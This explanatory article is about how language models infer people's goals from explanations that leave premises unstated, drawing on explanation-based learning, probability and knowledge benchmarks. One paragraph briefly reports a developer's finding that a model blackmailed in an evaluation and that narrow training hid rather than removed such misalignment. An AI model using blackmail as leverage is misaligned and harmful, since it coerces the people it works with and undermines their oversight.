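# Learning Goals from Explanations That Rely on Knowledge a Language Model Was Never Trained On

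## Why an explanation of a goal needs background knowledge

A goal explanation is a statement of what someone wants together with a reason for it, such as "wake me early if it snows, because I have to be at work on time". People often give such explanations to one another, and now also to AI systems that run on language models, which are programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. The reason is seldom complete. In this example, the speaker doesn't mention that snow slows traffic, because almost any listener knows it. The background theory is the set of facts and rules that a listener must already hold to see why the reason supports the goal. An assumed premise is a fact or rule that the explanation relies on but doesn't state.

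A language model takes most of its background theory from pretrained knowledge, which is stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), rather than from its context (the text it is given at the time of use). This works well for premises about snow and traffic. It works less well when the assumed premise concerns one person's private life or taste, a trade that few people write about, or an event after the training cutoff, the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. The model may then assume that the person had a common reason when the real one was unusual, and act on that assumption.

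The problem is older than language models. In the 1980s, researchers studied it in explanation-based learning, a branch of machine learning. They wrote out the background theory by hand, so they could see exactly what a learner needed to know before it could use an explanation, and what happened when some of that knowledge was missing.

### What a reason adds to an instruction

The reason for an instruction helps a learner decide about cases the instruction does not cover. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to writing instructions for the company's language model Claude, contrasts the order "NEVER use ellipses" with a version explaining that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and cannot pronounce ellipses. The guide recommends the second version because Claude can generalise from the explanation. The reason also gives a model grounds to avoid arrows and emoticons,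 which the order does not mention, and to allow an ellipsis in a file that will not be read aloud. The model can draw these conclusions only if it has already learned roughly what speech engines can and cannot pronounce.

Two people can give the same instruction but want it followed in different cases. *Conversational Neuro-Symbolic Commonsense Reasoning* (Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who asks Bob to wake her early whenever it snows at night. If she wants to get to work on time, Bob should wake her only on a working day and only after enough snow to slow the traffic, but if she wants to see snow for the first time, a flurry is enough. The researchers collected 160 if-then-because commands from volunteers, and annotators added the conditions that the speakers had left out. For "Remind me to bring an umbrella", said by someone who wants to stay dry when it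 rains, they added that the reminder should come before the speaker leaves the house, and only if the speaker will be outdoors.

Some evidence from training suggests that reasons carry over to new situations better than examples do. Anthropic's *teaching claude why* reports that training on prompts very similar to a blackmail test lowered the rate of blackmail on that test but did not improve the model's results on a separate alignment assessment. Anthropic calls such narrow training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The company got its best results by teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others, or by training it on richer descriptions of its character. This is a developer's report on shaping a model's general conduct, so it is only indirect evidence of whether a model can understand what one user wants.

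### Explanation-based learning

Most methods of learning from examples compare many examples and keep what they have in common. Explanation-based learning needs only one because it also uses background knowledge. *Explanation-Based Learning* (Ellman, 1987) illustrates this with the card game hearts, in which players must follow suit if they can, the highest card of the suit led takes the trick, and each heart in a trick gives its winner a penalty point. When someone leads the eight of hearts, a teacher holding the queen, seven, four and two of hearts plays the seven. A student who can see the teacher's hand can work out why. It is better to lose a trick that contains hearts and to get rid of high cards early, and the seven is the highest heart that is sure to lose.

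This reasoning doesn't use the score, the trick number or the teacher's cards in other suits. If the student drops those facts, what remains is a rule to play the highest legal card that is sure to lose a trick containing hearts. On a later hand, in a trick where spades were led, a student who holds the ace, eight and four of spades would follow the rule by playing the eight. Ellman adds that the literature of the time cited no experiment showing that people learn from single examples in this way, though he thinks textbooks give some evidence that they do.

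*Explanation-Based Generalization* (Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli, 1986) describes a general form of the method that takes four inputs. One of its examples is about when it is safe to stack one object on another.

- The target concept is what the learner has to recognise. Here, an object x is safe to stack on an object y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. The definition is correct but hard to apply, because nobody has labelled the objects "lighter".
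- The training example is a single case: a red box on a blue end table. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1.
- The domain theory is the background theory under its older name. Its rules state that weight is volume times density, that x is lighter than y if x has the smaller weight, and that an end table weighs 5 unless something indicates otherwise.
- The operationality criterion limits the terms in which the learner may state its result. It may use properties that appear in descriptions of examples, such as volume, density and kind of object, and tests that are easy to carry out, such as comparing two numbers. "Lighter" does not qualify.

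The learner first proves that the example fits the target concept. The box has a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, so it weighs 0.1. The other object is an end table, so it weighs 5. The box is lighter than the table, so it is safe to stack the box on the table.

Next the learner generalises the proof. It works backwards from the conclusion to find what had to be true at each step for the rule to apply, substituting variables for particular objects and numbers wherever the rules allow. It drops the colours and the fact that the upper object is a box, because no step used them. It keeps the end table, because the proof relied on a rule about end tables, and the number 5, which came from that rule rather than from the example. The result is a new rule that x is safe to stack on y if y is an end table and the volume of x times its density is less than 5. The learner can now judge whether a green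 crate it has never seen is safe to stack on an end table, provided it has the crate's volume and density.

In a sense, the learner has learned nothing new. Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, describes the method as a way to make usable what a system already knows in principle, since the rule followed from the domain theory before the learner saw a box. The example only showed which consequence was worth working out. The rule can therefore be no better than the theory behind it. If the theory gives the wrong default weight for end tables, the rule will be wrong for every box.

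When a person explains a goal, they state the instruction and one piece of the proof, and the listener has to construct the rest. "If it snows" gives the beginning of the chain and "because I have to be at work on time" gives the end, but the listener has to supply the step in between, that snow slows traffic. The completed chain also applies to other cases where the same reasoning holds. Black ice slows traffic too, so a good listener might also wake the commuter for ice. Whether that is right depends on the step about traffic, which the speaker never mentioned.

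### How a background theory fails

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli distinguished three faults in a domain theory. The theory is incomplete if it lacks something the proof requires. Without the rule about the weight of end tables, the learner cannot show that the box is lighter. The theory is inconsistent if the learner can derive contradictory statements from it, as could happen if a second rule gave end tables a weight of 0.05. It is intractable if the proof exists but would take too much computation to find. The rules of chess, for example, in principle determine the best move in every position, but no computer can work through all the possible continuations.

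When a theory is incomplete in this way, the proof stops at a point that anyone can inspect, and that point shows which piece of knowledge to look for. The program starts from the statement to be proved and looks for a rule with that conclusion. It then tries to prove the rule's conditions in the same way, until it reaches known facts. If it needs the weight of the table and finds no rule or fact about it, the search fails. *The Classification, Detection and Handling of Imperfect Theory Problems* (Rajamoney and DeJong, 1987) calls the result a broken explanation.

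CORGI, the system that Arabshahi and colleagues built for if-then-because commands, used 228 handwritten facts and rules to try to prove that a requested action would achieve the stated goal. When a proof failed, CORGI used the point of failure to choose a question for the user, such as "How do I know if 'I remain dry'?" In a study with 28 participants and ten commands, it completed none of the tasks without the users' answers. With them, it completed 15.61% of the tasks for novice users and 35% for expert users. Both rates are low, and the researchers attribute much of the shortfall to the program's limited ability to process language.

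Rajamoney and DeJong also describe a kind of incompleteness that does not stop the proof. Suppose a system observes someone heating a mixture of alcohol and water, and an unknown liquid collecting in a second, cold container. The system's background knowledge includes the fact that a boiling liquid gives off vapour, which flows to the cooler container and condenses there, but not which of the two liquids boils first. It can therefore build three complete explanations, in which the collected liquid is alcohol, water, or a mixture of both. Each is consistent under some assumption about the boiling points, but only the alcohol explanation describes a way of separating the two liquids that would be worth learning. A system that accepted the first explanation it found would show no sign of the problem. Rajamoney and DeJong propose an experiment to determine which explanation is correct.

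### The language model in place of the theory

The main weakness of explanation-based learning was that people had to write the domain theory by hand. Rajamoney and DeJong considered it virtually impossible to encode just the right knowledge for a complex domain. Language models could later acquire much of that knowledge from text. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations* (2021) argues that explanations had become practical to learn from because large language models store a great deal of knowledge in their parameters and can infer the task from the input.

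The group that made CORGI also made an early attempt to combine the two approaches. In *Conversational Multi-Hop Reasoning with Neural Commonsense Knowledge and Symbolic Logic Rules*, Arabshahi, Lee and colleagues (2021) added COMET, a language model trained to complete statements of everyday knowledge. Their new system, CLUE, queries COMET repeatedly and joins the answers into a chain from the action to the goal. For a user who wanted an umbrella in bad weather "because I want to stay warm", CLUE offered five candidate links, and the user picked the second, "Because I stay dry".

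In this work, the best search found a link from action to goal that an expert accepted for 67 of 132 commands. The system ranked the accepted link first for only 42 of these, so for the other 25 it would have used a worse premise if nobody had checked. Users confirmed 64.86% of the chains that CLUE showed them. For a full proof, CLUE had to connect both the state and the action to the goal, and with COMET alone it managed this for 12.8% of the commands. COMET is small and old by present standards, and a current language model would do much better on facts about umbrellas. But the researchers thought that no source of knowledge was likely to cover some of the commands. One came from a potter who, whenever the gas kiln had fired, wanted a list of the pots she had put on the glaze shelf since the last firing. A current model can probably work out what a glaze shelf is for, but its training data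 would not include which pots are on hers.

A present-day model can write the whole theory itself. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a procedure in which the model writes an explanation as a series of if-then steps and then converts them into Prolog, a programming language in which the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. For example, given the premise that Tom's pancreas was injured, the model writes rules that lead from a dysfunctional pancreas to reduced insulin production and then to high blood sugar. The proof is of the same type as the one about the box and the table, except that the rules did not exist until the model wrote them for this proof.

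With a language model, there is no longer a visible stop when knowledge is missing. The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so if someone asks it for the missing link, some candidate is always the most likely. The same procedure asks the model to explain each of two possible answers to a question. For example, one question asks whether a balloon expanded because someone blew into it or because someone pricked it, so the model has to write a chain of rules for the pricked balloon too. Any check on the quality of that chain has to be a separate, later step. A model may abstain by replying that it lacks the information, but it does so because its training made that reply likely, whereas CORGI stopped because it had no way to continue.

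An invented premise can also be true but irrelevant. Arabshahi and colleagues queried COMET about closed windows, for a user who wanted the windows shut before a thunderstorm to keep the house dry. COMET returned that closed windows block the sun and keep the house warm. Both statements are correct, so a fact-checker would pass them. The only way to catch the mistake is to notice that neither statement connects closing the windows with keeping the house dry.

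Three invented requests show where such gaps are likely:

- Someone tells a scheduling assistant to "keep Thursday evenings free, because Mira is in town", and only the speaker and a few friends know who Mira is.
- A violin restorer tells a purchasing assistant to order hide glue and not the strongest wood glue, "because the top will have to come off again", relying on the trade knowledge that a hide-glue joint can be opened without splitting the wood.
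- A manager tells a procurement system to "choose supplier B, because of last month's ruling", when the court gave the ruling after the model's training cutoff.

In each of them, the model can supply a common reason that sounds plausible. People keep evenings free to have dinner with visitors, choose glue because it holds, and choose suppliers on price.

### The same problem in terms of probability

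Hand-written theories treat a premise as present or absent. People and language models are usually in between, with several possible premises in mind and more confidence in some than in others. A simple formula expresses what an ideal listener should then conclude:

P(g | e) ∝ P(g) × Σ_T P(e | g, T) × P(T)

Here g is a goal the person might have, e is the explanation they gave, and T is one possible background theory, meaning a full set of assumptions about how the world works and what the person's life is like. P(g) is the prior, or how likely the listener thinks the goal is before considering the explanation. P(T) is how likely the listener thinks the theory is. P(e | g, T) is the probability that a person with goal g would give this explanation if T were true. Σ_T means that the listener calculates the product for every theory and adds the results. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".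 After doing this for each goal, the listener scales the numbers so that they add up to 1, which gives P(g | e), the probability of the goal given the explanation. The formula assumes that the theories are equally credible whichever goal the person has. If they aren't, P(T | g) replaces P(T).

The commuter example can be worked through with invented numbers. The listener considers two goals, to be woken only after heavy snow or to be woken after any snow, and gives each a prior probability of 0.5. It also considers two theories. In the first, only heavy snow delays the journey. In the second, any snow delays it, because the speaker lives on a steep lane that no plough reaches. The speaker gives the reason "to be at work on time" with probability 0.5 when the goal suits the theory and 0.05 when it does not. If the listener gives the steep lane a probability of 0.05, the probability of hearing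 that reason, summed over the two theories, is 0.4775 for the heavy-snow goal and 0.0725 for the any-snow goal. Since the priors are equal, the listener ends up about 87% confident in heavy snow only and 13% in any snow. A neighbour who knows about the lane gives the second theory a probability of 1 and ends up about 91% confident in any snow. The two heard the same words and started with the same prior over goals, but disagree because they hold different background theories.

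A listener that has never thought of the lane gives it a probability of zero, and its confidence in heavy snow rises from 87% to 91%. Leaving out the true theory can therefore make a listener more confident in a wrong conclusion.

Mira's case can also go wrong if, under each of the listener's theories, the speaker is equally likely to say "because Mira is in town" whatever they want done with the evenings. The sum over theories is then the same for every goal, so it cancels when the listener scales the probabilities to add up to one. That leaves P(g | e) equal to P(g), and the listener acts exactly as it would have without the explanation.

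Scaling also hides how improbable the explanation was. Before scaling, the numbers for all the goals add up to the overall probability of hearing this explanation. If that total is very small, the listener has no theory in which the person's words make much sense, which is the closest the formula comes to representing a broken explanation. After scaling, the numbers always add up to 1, so the answer looks as firm as any other. A language model does not carry out this calculation step by step, so the formula is best treated as a standard for comparison. It helps distinguish cases where the model misreads a reason because it lacks the right theory from overrides, where the model acts on its prior even though the stated reason points the other way.

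In the supplier example, the model's theories may be out of date, not just thin. If its training data contain an earlier ruling on the same contract terms that favoured supplier A, the model has a detailed and well-supported theory about what "the ruling" means, and gives it a high P(T). Reading the manager's sentence more carefully would not reveal the mistake because, apart from the words "last month", the sentence fits the old ruling as well as the new one.

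## Listing what an explanation takes for granted

People have to identify a missing premise before they can supply it. Those who build or judge a system can identify it by writing the explanation as a short argument, similar to a proof in explanation-based learning, though ordinary sentences are enough.

### The procedure

1. Write the instruction as the conclusion, and the stated reason as the first premise.
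2. Add premises until the conclusion follows. If someone could accept every premise and still reject the conclusion, something is missing. Then cross out the added premises one at a time, and drop any that the conclusion can do without.
3. Look for a different set of premises that leads from the same reason to the same instruction. If there is one, keep both lists.
4. Label each added premise by where a learner could have picked it up.

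The crossing-out in step 2 removes statements that are true but do no work, such as COMET's remark that closed windows block the sun. Six labels cover most cases:

- **Common knowledge** appears in almost any large collection of text. Snow slows traffic.
- **Published specialist knowledge** is in manuals, textbooks or journals that few people read. A restorer can open a hide-glue joint without splitting the wood.
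- **Unpublished practice** passes from one worker to another. One workshop thins its glue by a certain amount when it expects to take the top off again.
- **A private fact** concerns one person's life or belongings. The commuter lives on a steep lane that no plough reaches.
- **Personal taste** covers what someone likes, dislikes or puts first. Alice would get up early to see a few flakes of snow.
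- **A recent event** happened after the model's training cutoff. A court ruled on supplier contracts last month.

A label holds only for a particular model at a particular time. Last month's ruling is a recent event for today's model, but a model trained next year may have been trained on several commentaries about it. The list could also go on indefinitely, since any premise can be split into smaller ones. It is sensible to stop when every likely listener would fill in the remaining steps the same way.

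### Two readings of one sentence

"Keep Thursday evenings free, because Mira is in town" becomes an argument with one stated premise, that Mira is in town, and the conclusion that the assistant should leave Thursday evenings empty. The conclusion doesn't follow from that premise alone, because people don't keep evenings free for everyone who is in town.

Suppose the speaker wants to see Mira. She comes for work every Thursday this month and leaves on Friday morning, so Thursday evening is the only time they could meet. If the assistant books something else, the speaker will miss her.

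Now suppose the speaker wants to avoid Mira. The speaker's friends have dinner together every Thursday, and the assistant normally adds the dinner to the calendar. This month the friends have invited Mira too. The speaker would rather stay home, so the assistant should stop adding the dinner.

Both arguments are complete, and both lead the speaker to keep Thursday evening free. Then one week Mira arrives early, on Wednesday, and a friend invites the speaker to dinner that night.

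| | The speaker wants to see Mira | The speaker wants to avoid Mira | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursdays this month | Mira is free only on Thursday evening | Mira joins the friends' Thursday dinner | Private fact |
| The speaker's wish | To spend an evening with her | Not to meet her | Personal taste |
| General rule | A person with another booking can't have dinner with Mira | A person who stays away from a dinner doesn't meet the guests | Common knowledge |
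| *Thursday evening* | *Leave it empty* | *Leave it empty* | *Stated instruction* |
| *Wednesday dinner with Mira* | *Accept* | *Decline* | *New case* |

The general rule is the only one of the three premises in each column that a model can have learned from its training data. The model would probably choose the first column, which gives the more common reason for clearing an evening.

The table leaves out who Mira is because, once the list includes what the speaker wants, the conclusion follows whether she is a friend, a former business partner or a sister. Her identity is useful only as evidence of what the speaker wants, and it can be weak evidence. An assistant that learned Mira was the speaker's sister still wouldn't know whether to accept the Wednesday dinner.

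### Learning by failing to explain

In standard explanation-based learning, a learner that couldn't finish its proof learned nothing from the example. Hall (1988), in *Learning by Failing to Explain*, objected that such a learner may already understand nearly all of the example. He describes an adder, a circuit that adds binary numbers, which matches a design the learner knows except that one exclusive-or gate is built in an unfamiliar way. An exclusive-or gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The learner should explain the rest of the adder and conclude that it lacks a rule for building that gate. Hall compares this to a student who can name the step in a proof that she doesn't understand, and is therefore better off than one who is lost throughout.

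Hall's program, PA, takes two diagrams of the same circuit, one high-level and one more detailed. It has a set of rules for replacing one piece of a circuit with another that does the same job. PA applies these rules to the high-level diagram to make it resemble the detailed one, and matches the two diagrams inwards from their shared inputs and outputs. When it gets stuck, it removes everything that matches. The two fragments left over must do the same job, because the whole circuits do and PA has matched the rest. PA conjectures that the fragments are interchangeable and adds this to its rules.

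In one of Hall's examples, the first diagram contains a multiplexer (a switch that passes on one of two inputs) with one input that is always zero. The second has an AND gate in the same place, and PA can explain this difference with four rules it already has. The remaining difference is that the first diagram has an exclusive-or gate followed by a delay of one clock cycle, while the second has the same gate with a delay on each input. PA has no rule for moving a delay from one side of the gate to the other, so it proposes one.

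A fragment can be left over even when no knowledge is missing. When Hall let PA look only two rule applications ahead, it failed to explain one circuit and proposed a "new" rule that already followed from the rules it had. With three, it explained the whole circuit without a new rule. A language model may likewise list a premise as missing when it learned the premise in training but failed to connect it to the request.

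The order of work carries over well to language models. An assistant that first explains what it can about the Mira request then only has to find out what connects her presence with an empty Thursday. That narrow question is much easier to look up or ask about than a general sense that the request is unclear.

PA's last step, forming a new rule, does not transfer well to language models. The unfamiliar part of the circuit was in the diagram, so PA only had to work out where it began and ended. The speaker's sentence leaves out a premise, and however carefully a model explains the rest, at least two different premises would fill the gap. The model can't take its conjecture from the example, as PA could. It has to rely on pretrained knowledge, which is where the usual reason comes from.

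In PA, a person also checked whether each use of a rule kept the circuit working, so a poor conjecture could waste time but couldn't produce a faulty design. If a scheduling assistant accepts the Wednesday invitation on a false premise, there may be no check until the speaker sees the calendar.

Another difference is how much is missing. In *A Survey of Machine Learning Systems Integrating Explanation-Based and Similarity-Based Methods*, Danyluk (1989) criticised an earlier version of Hall's method for needing a theory that lacked at most one rule. Hall acknowledged a related weakness in the 1988 version. If a circuit uses several unknown rules, PA may combine them into one rule that is too specific to reuse much. If an unknown rule applies near the inputs or outputs, PA may propose almost the whole circuit as a single new rule. His remedy was to re-examine old conjectures whenever PA learned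 something new. He ran about 20 tests of PA, none of them on designs from working engineers. The Mira request lacks two premises, and they depend on each other because different facts about Thursday matter if the speaker wants to avoid her.

Some systems of the period asked a person instead. Danyluk describes DISCIPLE, which planned the manufacture of loudspeakers and asked its user for a rule when it couldn't complete a plan. It then looked for reasons the rule worked, and the user chose the best one. Danyluk thought this made the learned rules reliable but placed a heavy burden on the user.

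### When the gap does no harm

A system doesn't have to fill every gap. If all the assistant does is leave Thursday evenings empty, the speaker gets what they asked for on either reading. If Mira cancels a visit, both reasons lapse for that week, and the assistant can release the evening without knowing which one applied.

One way to test whether the gap needs filling is to list the decisions the system is likely to face and work out each one under every set of premises found in step 3. If the answers agree, the gap can be left unfilled. If they differ, the system needs the missing premise before it makes that decision, though not necessarily before it starts work.

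The violin restorer's request passes this test as long as the supplier has hide glue in stock, because the assistant can just order it. If the supplier has run out, the assistant has to choose a substitute. An assistant that knows the joint must open again will look for another glue that releases. One that has assumed the restorer wanted to save money may buy a cheap permanent glue, and the wood may split the next time someone takes the top off.

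In both examples, the harm comes from extending the goal to a case that the instruction doesn't cover. Making an exception to the instruction also extends the goal. Suppose a colleague offers the speaker a theatre ticket for Thursday. A speaker who wants to see Mira would refuse it, but one who wants to avoid her might be glad to go. An assistant that follows the instruction literally would decline the ticket in both cases, and in the second the speaker would miss a pleasant evening. Accepting the Wednesday dinner because of a wrong reading is worse, since it causes the meeting the speaker was trying to prevent.

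These mistakes are hard to anticipate. Both readings predict a month of empty Thursdays, so that result gives no evidence about which premise the assistant has assumed. An evaluation that checks only whether a system carries out stated instructions also can't show which premise the system has assumed.

### A test of extended preferences

Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested extension directly. Their benchmark, RealPref, has 100 invented users, each with ten "original" preferences that come up in conversations with an assistant and three "generalised" preferences that never come up but share an underlying reason with some of the original ones. One user avoids classic fine dining, prefers artist-run guesthouses to hotel chains and enjoys unconventional make-up. The generalised preference is that she dislikes formulaic blockbusters and prefers independent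 films, because she values originality. In the procedure above, this means the model has to recover a premise about personal taste and apply it to a new case.

In the comparison of the two kinds, the users revealed their original preferences gradually, through experiences they mentioned over several conversations. The researchers mixed in unrelated conversations until the history reached about 37,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then answered an open question, such as a request for a recommendation, that didn't hint at the preference. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the answers from 1 to 5 for awareness of the preference, fit with it and usefulness. On a sample of 100 answers, its scores correlated at 0.88 with those of human judges.

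The questions were open because multiple-choice options can give away the answer. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite multiple-choice questions without the conversations, it still picked the right option 56% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For example, in a question about someone who dislikes gym routines, three of the options were routine workouts, so the correct one stood out.

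The study covered seven models, including GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Without extra help, the models scored lower on generalised preferences than on original ones. The researchers then reminded the models before the question to recall the preferences in the conversation history and give an answer that fitted them. This raised the scores for generalised preferences. With the reminder, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B scored higher on generalised preferences than they had on original ones without it. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini also improved, but stayed below their unaided scores for original preferences.

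So part of the problem was that the models didn't use information already in the history. The three models that improved most may still be worse at extending a preference than at following one, since a reminder would probably raise their scores on the original preferences too. The results for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini suggest that extending a preference is harder in itself.

The benchmark also favours usual reasons more than real life would. GPT-4.1 inferred the generalised preferences from the original ones, and the researchers checked that each inference was reasonable. The correct answer is therefore the one a language model found plausible, and no real person can contradict it. Someone who loves artist-run guesthouses may also love blockbusters. The researchers' criteria allow inferences only between neighbouring areas of life, such as from work emails to project reports, yet their example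 goes from restaurants, hotels and make-up to films. A high score shows that a model extends preferences in the expected direction, but not that it can notice when a particular person is an exception.

The reminder could help because the history contained the evidence. If the assistant's context contains nothing more about Mira, telling it to recall the speaker's preferences would not reduce its uncertainty about Wednesday.

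## Checking whether the model has the specialist knowledge

The model may or may not have learned a premise labelled "published specialist knowledge" or "unpublished practice". The likelihood depends on how much text about the premise exists.

- **Common in the field's texts.** Most guides to violin repair explain that heat and moisture soften hide glue, so a restorer can open the joint. A current model has probably learned this.
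- **Published but rare.** One article in a trade journal might report that a certain maker's varnish turns white when it gets damp. More training data can include the article, but the model may still not retain the fact.
- **Not written down.** This may be local practice, such as how much one workshop thins its glue, or tacit skill, such as a restorer's feel for when a seam is about to give. No amount of extra text helps until someone writes it down. A workshop could record its glue mixture in a minute, but the restorer may be unable to put the feel of a seam into words.

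### Why models learn rare facts poorly

Each prediction a model makes during training adjusts its weights slightly. A fact that appears in thousands of documents, in many wordings, produces thousands of adjustments in roughly the same direction, while one that appears only once produces very few, and later text can undo them.

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) measured how a model's accuracy on a question varies with the number of relevant training documents. "Long-tail" knowledge means the many facts that each appear rarely. For a question about the city where Dante was born, the researchers counted the training documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents, and more than 55% when there were about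 10,000.

For the rarest facts, the number of documents that mention only one half of the fact, such as only Dante or only Florence, did not predict accuracy. So a model may have been trained on many documents about a violin maker and many about varnish without learning how that maker's varnish reacts to damp.

People who were given the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare questions aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to selected questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents but changed little on those that had lost only a few, because the original model already did poorly on them.

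The researchers doubted that larger collections of text would help much, because collections that different groups had assembled independently contained largely the same facts in similar proportions. Adding another would mostly repeat common facts. Larger models did better, but if the measured trend held, BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times its actual size, to match people on questions about rare facts.

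That forecast now looks too pessimistic for specialist knowledge in general. Recent models have improved quickly on hard expert questions (scores are in the next part), although nobody has counted the training documents relevant to those questions. Extra text can also help more than Kandpal and colleagues expected, at least at a small scale. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) reports that small models trained on 100 million words understood rare words better than models of the same size trained on 10 million.

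Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey the research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and describe persistent failures on rare and domain-specific knowledge. According to *RPDR* (2026), models tend to confuse rare facts with more popular ones. This matters for goal explanations because the wrong fact is then the more popular one, so a non-expert reader will find it plausible.

### What AA-Omniscience measures

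Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a benchmark of specialist knowledge. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 generated the questions from authoritative publications, and filtering removed ambiguous or easy ones.

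The model answers questions without documents or search. It is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model sorts the answers into four groups: correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a). One question is about the heat content of a kind of coke, in millions of Btu per ton to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

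The benchmark has three measures:

Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, which also include abstentions and partial answers. It is easy to misread as the share of all questions that the model gets wrong.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shows how accuracy, hallucination rate and the index are related. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page listed it with an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model, and an index of 20. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives its hallucination rate as about 86%. Out of 100 questions, then, GPT-5.5 answered 57 correctly. It gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43, which is about 37 questions, and declined to answer or was partially correct on the remaining six. Subtracting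 the 37 wrong answers from the 57 correct ones gives the index of 20. The 86% comes from a slightly lower reasoning setting than the other two figures, but since the results agree, the rate at the higher setting must be close to it.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. On the *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest index, 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

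The formulas make it possible to work out the missing figures for some models. These are approximate numbers per 100 questions, and rounding means that a row may not add up to exactly 100:

| Model | Questions in the set | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6,000 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3,000 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 3,000 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 |

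The first row can't be compared directly with the other two because the question sets differ. On the original 6,000 questions, the best accuracy was 39% when the benchmark appeared in 2025. Artificial Analysis reported that it had risen to 67% by September 2026. Leaked questions probably don't explain the rise, because in version 1.1 the models' average scores on the published questions and the ones Artificial Analysis keeps private differ by only 0.2 points.

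### What the scores mean for an expert's reason

When GPT-5.5 couldn't give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one about six times out of seven, despite instructions to admit ignorance. An assistant that receives the violin restorer's order may have no such instructions. It also has to notice that the order depends on a fact about glue, because nobody asks it about glue. Whether models can do this is a separate problem.

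A reason may also rely on several specialist premises. If each of two premises has an independent 57% chance of being in the model's knowledge, the chance that both are is only about 32%.

These figures don't apply directly to everyday trade knowledge. The benchmark's questions are meant to be answerable only by experts, whereas many of the reasons experts give rely on facts found in standard manuals. A high overall score also doesn't show that a model knows a particular field. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health.

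None of the six domains is a craft, and every question comes from a published source. The benchmark therefore provides no evidence about unpublished practice.

For a system that can consult the expert or a manual, the last two rows of the table suggest a reason to prefer Gemini 4 Carbon, even though it has less of the specialist knowledge than Fable 5.1. The system can look for the missing fact when a model declines to answer, but may have no reason to look when the model gives a wrong answer. A low hallucination rate isn't enough on its own, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and be useless.

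### Knowing facts, covering a field and applying the facts

Each AA-Omniscience question tests one fact, but extending an expert's reason can require a set of facts. If hide glue is out of stock, an assistant that can't list all the glues that release may overlook the best substitute.

*KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,183 requests to list every member of a fixed set, such as the 88 official constellations. It also used these lists to create 4,800 multiple-choice questions that don't mention that a complete list is needed. To answer one, a model might have to sort the constellations into groups, count each group and compare the totals.

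The researchers scored the lists with F1, which is lower when a model omits members of the set or includes false entries. A perfect list scores 100. The 11 openly available models they tested scored between 5 and 37 on the lists. The models answered between 16% and 44% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with the 10% to 12.5% expected from guessing.

The models that made the best lists often weren't the best at using them. Mistral Small scored 33 on the lists but answered only 20% of the questions correctly, while Qwen3.5-27B scored 12 on the lists and had the highest share of correct answers, at 44%. Across individual questions, the correlation between the two scores was almost zero. This may understate the relationship, because the researchers combined the results of all the models, and better lists might still go with better answers within a single model.

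A further experiment gave clearer evidence. The models averaged 31.9% accuracy when given only the question, 33.9% when also given the complete list, and 34.1% when told to reason step by step without the list. With both the list and the instruction to reason step by step, they averaged 46.8%. They averaged only 33.3% when asked to write their own list before answering.

So supplying the facts helped little unless the model also worked through them, and even then the models got more than half of the questions wrong. The strongest current models were not in this experiment and would probably do better. Zhang and colleagues separately tested Gemini 3 Flash with step-by-step reasoning, and it answered 65% correctly. They examined 100 of its mistakes and attributed 42 to missing knowledge, 38 to applying knowledge incorrectly, 17 to not recognising what the question required and three to faults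 in the test.

The sets in KnowledgeBerg are mostly short, with a median of 12 members, and their membership is mostly settled. Experts in a trade, however, may disagree about which materials are suitable, so checking the model's knowledge for a real workshop requires someone who knows which view the people there take.

### A procedure for checking specialist premises

A builder can check the premises behind one expert's explanations without a large benchmark.

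1. **Turn each premise into questions with answers that an expert can mark.** The premise that a hide-glue joint opens without splitting the wood becomes "What happens to the wood when someone takes apart a joint made with hide glue?"
2. **Ask in a new conversation, without the explanation.** The restorer's sentence gives the answer away. Anyone who reads that she wants hide glue "because the top will have to come off again" can guess that hide glue releases. The model should also have no access to search, since the aim is to test its pretrained knowledge.
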